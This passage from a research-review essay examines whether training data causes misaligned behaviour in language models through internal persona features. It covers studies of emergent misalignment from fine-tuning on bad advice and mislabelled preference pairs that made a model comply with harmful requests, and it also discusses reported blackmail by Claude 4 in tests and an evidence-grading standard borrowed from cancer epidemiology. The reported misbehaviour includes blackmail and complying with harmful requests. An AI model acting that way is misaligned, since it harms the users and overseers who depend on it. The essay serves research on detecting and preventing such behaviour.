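In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open models from three families. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice. They selected 126 features that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened and whose descriptions seemed relevant. About 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering, and one raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62% in Google's Gemma 3.

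They also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the features that had changed most. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20% across the three models at each feature's best strength, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Random features are a better control here than a random direction because fine-tuning had changed them too.

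Two other results make it harder to link training data to behavior through a feature. How much a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to suppress misalignment, and the strongest features in two of the models did not suppress it consistently across subjects. A causal claim therefore needs evidence that fine-tuning changes a feature and that the same feature controls the behavior, rather than evidence about two different features.

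Work on *convergent linear representations* suggests that different bad datasets change models in similar ways. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that separately fine-tuned misaligned models had converged on nearly the same direction in their activations. Nadaf measured the similarity in three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, and found a score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matched size. This supports the link from data to activations, but the shared change could still be a side effect of training rather than a cause of the misaligned behavior.

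Vetter and colleagues also looked for the origin of the persona features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature, and found many stories about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each of 23 features. This fine-tuning increased 21 of the features, and steering with any of the 23 could cause misalignment.

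Even so, training on such documents did not reliably make models misaligned. In the more thorough tests, which covered three of the features, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. The data changed the features, and changing the features strongly enough altered the behavior, but the data had little effect on the behavior. The increases in the features may have been too small, or the training may have disrupted the models too much for them to misbehave coherently.

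Question-and-answer pairs that another language model wrote from the same documents did produce misaligned answers, up to 10.4% of the time in Gemma 3. Similar pairs based on random documents produced them 4.0% of the time, so the documents' content contributed to the effect. The format or the machine-written style apparently mattered too.

### Can internals identify the data responsible?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, looked for the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers ranked the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained with 12 different seeds:

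| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

All the examples were bad advice, but some evidently contributed much more than others. Rankings from other models were usually less effective, so an example's influence depends partly on the model being trained. The rankings are based on gradients and don't use internal features, so the experiment tests only the link from data to behavior. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation of why some examples matter more.

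Other methods use a feature to calculate the score. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, used these vectors to predict which training examples would strengthen a trait:

score = v · (activations for the training reply − activations for the model's own reply)

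where v is the persona vector. If the projection onto an "evil" vector is 5 for a training reply and 1 for the reply the model would have written, the score is 4. A high score predicts that training on the example will move the model toward the trait, which is a prediction about the link from data to feature.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed that this score roughly approximates an influence function that targets the feature instead of the model's output. They tested the full influence function on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered a judge's "evil" score. Training only on selected high-scoring examples of insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 10%, compared with about 1% when training on the whole dataset.

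These retraining results confirm that the scores found influential data. They do not show that the data acted through the vector, because a method can find the right examples without using the mechanism by which they work. For example, Rosser and Lee report in an AI Alignment Forum post that they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and retrained a model after removing half of the mixture. Misalignment fell from 18.7% to 13.9% when they removed examples at random, to 2.7% when they chose them with a probe, and to zero when a language model chose them by reading the text. The language model had no access to the retrained model's activations, so successful filtering is weak evidence about the mechanism by which data affects behavior.

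Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a problem that arose unintentionally in the training of OLMo 2. One training stage used pairs of responses, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Before this stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterward, it often complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

The researchers built a vector from the difference in activations between the complying and refusing responses. The earlier model also complied when they added the vector to it, but only if the prompt included a formatting instruction. They then ranked 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses matched the vector. Many of the top pairs wrongly marked the harmful response as accepted.

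Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, but this also taught the model to refuse, so the 63% is better evidence about the original cause. The retraining results support the link from data to behavior, and the steering results support the link from vector to behavior. To test the whole chain, researchers would also need to hold the vector's activation at its earlier level while training on all the pairs.

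Rosser and Lee found that filtering is much less effective for broad habits. They studied seven habits of a version of OLMo 3 they had fine-tuned, including using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of documents that each method ranked highest generally worked no better than removing random documents, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. When the researchers trained a model only on coding problems, all the habits except refusal still appeared to some degree.

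Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned an assistant persona, which almost any chat data could bring out. If so, many different parts of the data would each be enough to produce the habits, but blocking the persona might still change them a lot. They did not test the persona directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Blocking the feature while the model learns

Nadaf tested the missing link in Qwen2.5-14B. To find a persona subspace (a set of several directions), the study gave the model the same neutral responses twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the differences in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf fixed the subspace before any misaligned model was involved, then removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad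 advice:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona subspace strongly activated | 45.4% |

The chain may be incomplete, because blocking the subspace may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all. The share of answers that followed the narrow lesson fell from 90% to zero. If the model never learned the lesson, we would not expect the lesson to spread. Nadaf notes that this measure came from the same alignment scores as the main result, so the fall is not independent evidence. The random subspace had the right number of dimensions but may have carried less of the model's activity, which would make it too weak a control.

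The timing of the block mattered too. Removing the subspace from a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, or about 10 of the 27.7 points. The subspace may be necessary for the misalignment to develop but account for only part of it afterward. A claim about a mediator therefore has to specify whether it concerns training or the finished model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided the problem of the lost lesson. In Llama 3.1-8B, they selected autoencoder features that had changed during fine-tuning on bad financial advice. Steering with these features could make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model behave better. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved past its original value in the harmful direction.

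The penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects and two seeds. Performance on the narrow task of giving bad advice fell by about 4%. The penalty is also closer to the reset in the worked example than Nadaf's block is, because it discourages a change from the original value instead of removing a whole part of the activations.

With much longer fine-tuning, the misalignment returned, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers. In shorter training, the data apparently acted mainly through the selected features, but it could also act through others. Blocking a feature during training can also backfire. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, although each condition had only one seed.

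Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment is the closest anyone has come to showing the full chain in one model. It supports the claim that, during fairly short fine-tuning, most of the bad advice's broad effect depended on the selected features. Its main weakness is the link from data to features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, so fine-tuning on any financial advice, good or bad, might have caused some of the changes. Vetter and colleagues compared good and bad advice in the same Llama model, but they used a different autoencoder at different layers, so their result does not cover these features. Fine-tuning the model on correct financial advice and measuring the same features would fill that gap.

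## Which combinations of evidence should count as established?

Every method of investigating a model's behavior can mislead, so a strong causal claim usually needs evidence from more than one. Researchers studying whether a chemical causes cancer have the same problem. They can't deliberately expose people to it, rats differ from people, and a chemical that damages cells in a dish may be harmless in the body.

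### How cancer researchers combine evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has detailed rules for such cases. Under IARC's *Preamble 2019* (2019), expert groups first grade three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from people is "sufficient" if studies show an association and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but they can't rule those out. Evidence from animals is normally sufficient if a chemical causes malignant tumors in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Evidence about mechanisms is "strong" if different experiments consistently show, for example, that the chemical damages DNA.

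The experts then combine the grades. The main combinations are:

| Evidence from people | Evidence from animals | Evidence about mechanisms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
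| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in people | Not classifiable (Group 3) |

A chemical needs strong evidence of some kind in people to reach Group 1, and no amount of animal evidence can replace it. Evidence about mechanisms can also weaken a case, as the last row shows. The experts may depart from the table in exceptional cases if they explain why.

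A small language model trained for an experiment is like the laboratory animal, and the released model is like the patient. By IARC's logic, showing what caused a released model's behavior would require good evidence from that model, no matter how many experiments were run on small ones.

IARC's groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. A Group 1 chemical may cause very few cancers, and a dataset could likewise be an established cause of a one-point rise in flattery. Group 3 does not mean that a chemical is safe. To conclude that the evidence suggests a chemical does not cause a cancer, IARC's experts need several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures and have narrow confidence intervals around no effect. Studies that follow people for much less than 30 years don't count toward this conclusion, because some cancers take more than 20 years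 to appear.

### Agreement between methods that fail differently

Triangulation means combining methods whose likely errors differ. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets five minimum criteria for it. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and the comparison must allow for differences in the timing and length of exposure. Researchers should also name each approach's main biases and, where possible, say in which direction each bias pushes the result.

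Suppose a claim is false, and each of two methods has a 20% chance of supporting it anyway. If their errors are unrelated, both will support it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, both will support it 20% of the time, so the second method adds nothing.

Two studies are especially useful together when their biases run in opposite directions, because their results can bound the true effect. Suppose a survey of models estimates that training on customer-service conversations raises flattery by 18 points, and a retraining experiment estimates 10. The survey's estimate is probably too high because developers who use such conversations also tend to reward agreeable answers, and the experiment's is probably too low because its judge model misses some compliments. If these are the main errors, the true effect is between 10 and 18 points.

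Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical methods applied to one dataset as triangulation, because the methods share its measurement errors and unmeasured confounders. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) runs eleven methods on the same observational data and pools the results into one score. It presents the score as a way to rank hypotheses, not as proof of a cause, which seems right. Three attribution methods that use the gradients of one trained model also share sources of error, as do a probe and an autoencoder that read the same activations, but an attribution score and a retraining experiment share fewer of them.

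The criterion about timing matters for models too. Documents about misaligned AIs raised one model's misalignment rate, measured after post-training, when they were added late in training, but lowered it when they were present throughout. Two experiments that add the same documents at different times may therefore produce different results and both be correct.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance. Otherwise, a team could run six analyses and report only the three that agree.

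### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, clarified that the first kind must show a correlation that remains after accounting for possible confounders. The second must show that some suitable mechanism exists, but researchers do not have to know its details.

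The argument for requiring evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism is that a correlation can have many explanations besides cause and effect. Williamson lists bias, chance, reverse causation, two things that happen to rise over the same years, and two measures that overlap in meaning. For example, two large studies linked the heaviest use of mobile phones to certain cancers, but IARC judged the evidence of a mechanism weak, and the causal claim was not established.

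Critics of requiring both kinds of evidence point out that Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, although researchers had not yet confirmed how. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "black box" view, on which epidemiologists can and should infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (2012) examined research on how institutions affect unemployment and found that the requirement did not hold there. The philosopher Donald Gillies has proposed a weaker version, in which the mechanism need only be plausible given what people already know.

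Part of this dispute disappears if one study can provide both kinds of evidence. Williamson accepts that clinical trials can provide evidence for a mechanism. In a retraining experiment that changes only the data, the data can affect the model's behavior only by changing its weights. If the effect is real, some mechanism must exist, so requiring separate evidence of one would add little. A known mechanism is much more valuable when a claim about data is based only on observation. When the claim is about a feature, the mechanism is itself in question.

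The thesis is that researchers "normally" need both kinds of evidence. The qualifier is there because some causes may not produce both. An overdetermined effect may not correlate with either of its causes. An absence, such as a gap in safety training, cannot act through a mechanism of its own. At most, researchers can study how the missing training would have prevented the behavior.

### What interpretability papers disclose

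Some researchers have proposed similar standards for work on models. Lin and Liu, who listed the identification assumptions behind common interpretability methods, want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

- Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a separate section.
- Test each main assumption, or say what result would count against it.
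- Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Their main complaint is that papers report a measure of success instead of these assumptions. For example, a paper may report a large effect from a patch without addressing whether the patch acted through a normally dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu examined 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. However, the two coders had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, and an abstract would not normally reveal whether a paper has such a section. A smaller audit, in which one coder also searched the main text, is better evidence. None of its ten papers had such a section, although six partly discussed their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the results do not estimate how common the problem is.

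In the larger audit, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a measure of success to support a causal claim without stating their assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between coders. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, 53.5% of claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. In 12.4% of claims, the wording was two rungs too high on Pearl's ladder of causation, as when a paper uses a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept. Treating phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless convention lowers the first figure to 47.0%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

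Seven language models did this annotation, each classifying every claim. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They may also share mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same text. Even so, readers cannot judge how strong a paper's evidence is from its verbs.

A third proposal, from Lamsiyah and colleagues, grades evidence according to the claim. Their survey of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders separates four kinds:

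| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | A label fits some chosen examples | The label predicts when the feature is active in new text | The label also survives near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
| What it predicts | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Predictions hold elsewhere, and the baseline had the same information |
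| Its role in a mechanism | Behavior changes, but controls are poor | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests also address reconstruction error and other pathways |
| Whether it can control a task | A few chosen successes | Results beat a baseline, and researchers check for side effects | Results last and beat alternatives tuned with equal care |

The same paper may therefore provide strong evidence that a feature predicts a behavior and weak evidence that it causes it.

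### A graded standard

The standard below is this reference's own synthesis, and no agency, journal or company has adopted it. It applies to one claim at a time, and the claim must specify its contrast, behavior, inputs and population. Each grade except "evidence against" also requires everything in the grade above it in the table.

| Grade | Data claim | Feature claim | Chain claim |
|---|---|---|---|
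| Associated | The data and the behavior go together in new cases, or an attribution score singles out the data | The feature and the behavior go together on new prompts | Evidence supports each link separately |
| Effect shown | Retraining on altered data, or a good natural experiment, changes the behavior by more than training runs plausibly vary | Ablating, patching or steering the feature changes the behavior on new prompts | Blocking or resetting the feature shrinks the data's effect on the behavior |
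| Supported in the tested setting | Models trained with the data differ from models trained with placebo data, in several runs and at the dose the claim concerns | An edit within the feature's normal range has a clearly larger effect than matched controls | The block beats a matched block, the model still learns the narrow lesson, and placebo data changes the feature less |
| Established | An approach with different main errors agrees, and the effect appears in the models the claim names | The same, and researchers have patched in both directions and tested other pathways | The same, and both links are established |
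| Evidence against | Removing the data and its likely substitutes has no effect, and the estimate is precise | Ablating the feature and its likely backups has no effect, and the method detects known effects | Blocking the feature leaves the data's effect intact, and the estimate is precise |

Each requirement rules out a particular error. Testing an association on new cases rules out patterns that researchers found only because they looked in many places. An experiment rules out confounders, which could still explain an association that holds on new cases. IARC accepts observational studies because better evidence is often unavailable. Researchers who study models can usually run experiments, so under this standard they should.

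An experiment may change more than the suspected cause. Placebo data rules out the effects of training on less text, and matched edits rule out the general damage from disturbing a model's activations. Several training runs are needed to rule out chance. A very strong intervention can suppress or produce a behavior even if its target didn't originally cause it, so the experiment also needs to test a realistic dose.

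Suppose the claim is that training data causes a behavior by changing an internal feature. Good evidence that the data changes the feature, and that the feature affects the behavior, is only enough to call them "associated", because the data may cause the behavior in some other way. Blocking the feature during training tests this. But if the block also stops the model from learning the narrow task it was trained on, the result doesn't show how training on that task leads to the broader behavior.

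Even a careful experiment can give the wrong result in every run, for example if its judge misreads one style of reply. Only a method with different weaknesses is likely to expose such an error, so a claim should count as established only if a second method of this kind also supports it. The evidence must also come from the models the claim names, because effects can change with a model's size and training recipe.

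A grade of "evidence against" requires removing likely substitutes, to rule out redundancy, and a precise estimate, to rule out that the study was too small to detect an effect. Failing a control is not enough for this grade. A claim that meets none of the grades remains unclassified, like a chemical in Group 3, and may still be true.

### Grading the cases

| Claim | Grade | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
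| The "Nerdy" reward made OpenAI's models mention goblins more in general | Associated | The reward tended to score outputs with creature words higher, and mentions rose during training. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without the reward. |
| A gap in safety training left Claude 4 prone to blackmail | Effect shown | Better safety training cut misbehavior in related tests from 22% to about 3%. It is still unclear which part of the training had been missing. |
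| Stories about evil AIs were the original source of the blackmail | Unclassified | Stories about good AIs reduced blackmail, but that is a remedy. Anthropic reported no comparison of models trained with and without the evil ones. |
| What documents say about AI changes a model's multiple-choice answers before post-training | Supported in the tested setting | Similar documents about aligned and misaligned AIs produced rates 42 points apart. Related models showed the same pattern. |
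| Ordinary web text about AI raises the rate of misaligned answers before post-training | Effect shown, provisionally | Filtering it out lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. The filter also removed neutral text, and each condition had one run. |
| A shared direction contributes to refusal in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Supported in the tested setting | Removing it ended 70% to 87% of refusals in three models. In one of them, directions for single kinds of refusal ended at most 14%. |
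| One direction is the only refusal mechanism | Evidence against | Researchers found other directions that control refusal. Removing the safety direction left many other refusals in place. |
| Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes models broadly misaligned | Established | Several teams found this in several model families. Correct advice on the same subjects had almost no such effect. |
| Bad advice does this through persona features | Effect shown | Holding selected features near their original values cut misalignment by 93%. The experiment did not test whether good advice changes the same features. |

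The fifth verdict is provisional because nobody has measured how much these answers vary between training runs. If they vary a lot, the claim becomes unclassified. The effect on finished chat models is even more doubtful, because most of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models disappeared after post-training.

The refusal claim does not count as established, partly because the measured effect depends so much on the test prompts. The claim that there is only one refusal mechanism is much easier to reject, because one well-tested counterexample is enough.

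The best-established cause is bad advice in fine-tuning data. Some teams compared training on bad advice with training on good advice, while others removed some of the bad examples and retrained, in one case with 12 seeds. These studies share a weakness, since they mostly rely on language models as judges. But in one of them, the gap between models trained on good and bad advice was too large for judging errors to plausibly explain. This evidence does not show that bad advice scattered through pretraining text has the same effect.

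### Will the grades become a checklist?

People have already turned Hill's viewpoints into a score sheet. In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain that researchers cite his lecture almost exclusively for a list of criteria, although he said explicitly that no set of rules can settle a question of cause and effect. Lin and Liu expect a similar problem with their own proposal, so they suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from stock phrases that authors copy from paper to paper.

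Linking each requirement to an error lets researchers waive the requirement when that error cannot occur, or ask for more evidence when a new error appears. For example, a team that edits a finished model does not need several training runs to show what the edit does to that model. A team whose judge was trained on the suspected data needs people to check the judge's ratings, even though the table doesn't mention this. As in IARC's rules, anyone who departs from the table should say why. A grade is more useful when the report names the requirement the claim failed, because readers then know which experiment to run next.

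### What if a method simply works?

Some researchers prefer to ask whether an interpretability method is useful. Joshi and colleagues describe an argument by Nanda and colleagues (2025) for *pragmatic interpretability*, which judges methods by their results on test tasks chosen to reflect a practical goal. This guards against valuing features that look meaningful but have no practical use. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the account of its role is wrong.

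Claims of usefulness also need good comparisons. On one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, directions computed from an autoencoder's features scored 42.3, while directions computed straight from the model's activations scored 84.5. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but anyone who tested only the autoencoder would have missed the better method.

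Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced the success also holds outside the task. They cite probes built on autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. A developer who wants to block one kind of prompt in one model need only measure whether an edit works, but if they expect it to work against new jailbreaks or in next year's model, they are relying on a claim about why it works.

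### What if retraining costs too much?

The researchers who studied text about AI could afford only one run per condition, and the largest commercial models cost vastly more to train. But many suspected causes enter late in training, so testing them means repeating only the later stage. OpenAI could test the goblin reward this way, starting from a checkpoint saved just before the reward was introduced. The objection about cost is strongest for claims about pretraining data in the largest models.

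IARC's second route into Group 1 suggests an alternative, because it combines sufficient evidence from animals with strong evidence about mechanisms in exposed people. For a large model, "established" could require three things in place of full retraining:

- Retraining experiments support the claim in smaller models of at least two sizes, trained with the same recipe.
- Researchers use those results to predict how a feature and the behavior will change in the large model as it trains on the data, and the prediction proves accurate.
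- Resetting that feature in the large model removes about as much of the behavior as the smaller models suggested.

Nobody knows how often this approach would give the right answer. Researchers could find out by trying it on medium-sized models and then retraining those models to check the answers.

If both routes are too expensive, the claim should keep its lower grade, because the cost of an experiment is not evidence of what its result would have been. Similarly, IARC does not move a chemical into Group 1 just because a trial on people would be unethical.

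### Acting on less evidence

At the end of his 1965 lecture, Hill distinguished between deciding what causes a disease and deciding what to do about it. He thought scientists should judge the evidence on its merits, regardless of the consequences, but that people making practical decisions should take the consequences into account. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. He would want better evidence before replacing an oil used in a factory, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. Phillips and Goodman consider the need to weigh harms and benefits one of the lecture's neglected lessons.

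A simple rule captures the idea. If p is the probability that a fix will work, B is its benefit if it does, and C is its cost, then the fix is worthwhile when

p × B > C, or p > C/B

Suppose reducing flattery is worth $50,000 to a developer. If replacing the customer-service conversations costs $2,000, the developer should do it if the chance of success is above 4%. If the fix requires retraining a model for $40,000, the chance must be above 80%. A reversible fix has a lower expected cost, because the developer can undo it if the model gets worse at helping customers.

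An association was therefore enough for OpenAI to remove the goblin reward, because it could easily do without it. Anthropic had good reason to improve its safety training without knowing where the blackmail came from, because it had directly measured the effect of that remedy. Filtering all text about AI from pretraining would need more evidence, because the model would lose useful knowledge that the developer could not easily restore.

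If a developer tries an easy fix and the behavior declines for another reason, people may stop looking for the real cause. The developer can reduce this risk by changing one thing at a time, at least in a small trial run.

Publishing a causal claim requires more evidence, because other people will build on it. Williamson calls a claim established when it meets the standard for use as evidence in evaluating other claims, which requires confidence that later findings will not overturn it. By the standard above, a developer should write "X caused Y" without qualification only if the claim is established. If the claim is supported in a tested setting, the developer should name the setting. For any lower grade, "we suspect" is more accurate. Anthropic's statement about evil AIs included such a hedge, but some news coverage dropped it.

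Assigning liability requires the most evidence, since by mistake someone could be punished for harm they did not cause. A court would need an established general claim and evidence about the particular case, such as a probability of causation above one half. However, this standard could reward developers for not investigating, because they control the training logs and checkpoints. A company that never runs the experiment needed to test causation can keep a claim against it at "associated" indefinitely. Courts or regulators could require the company to run the experiment or give independent researchers enough access to run it.
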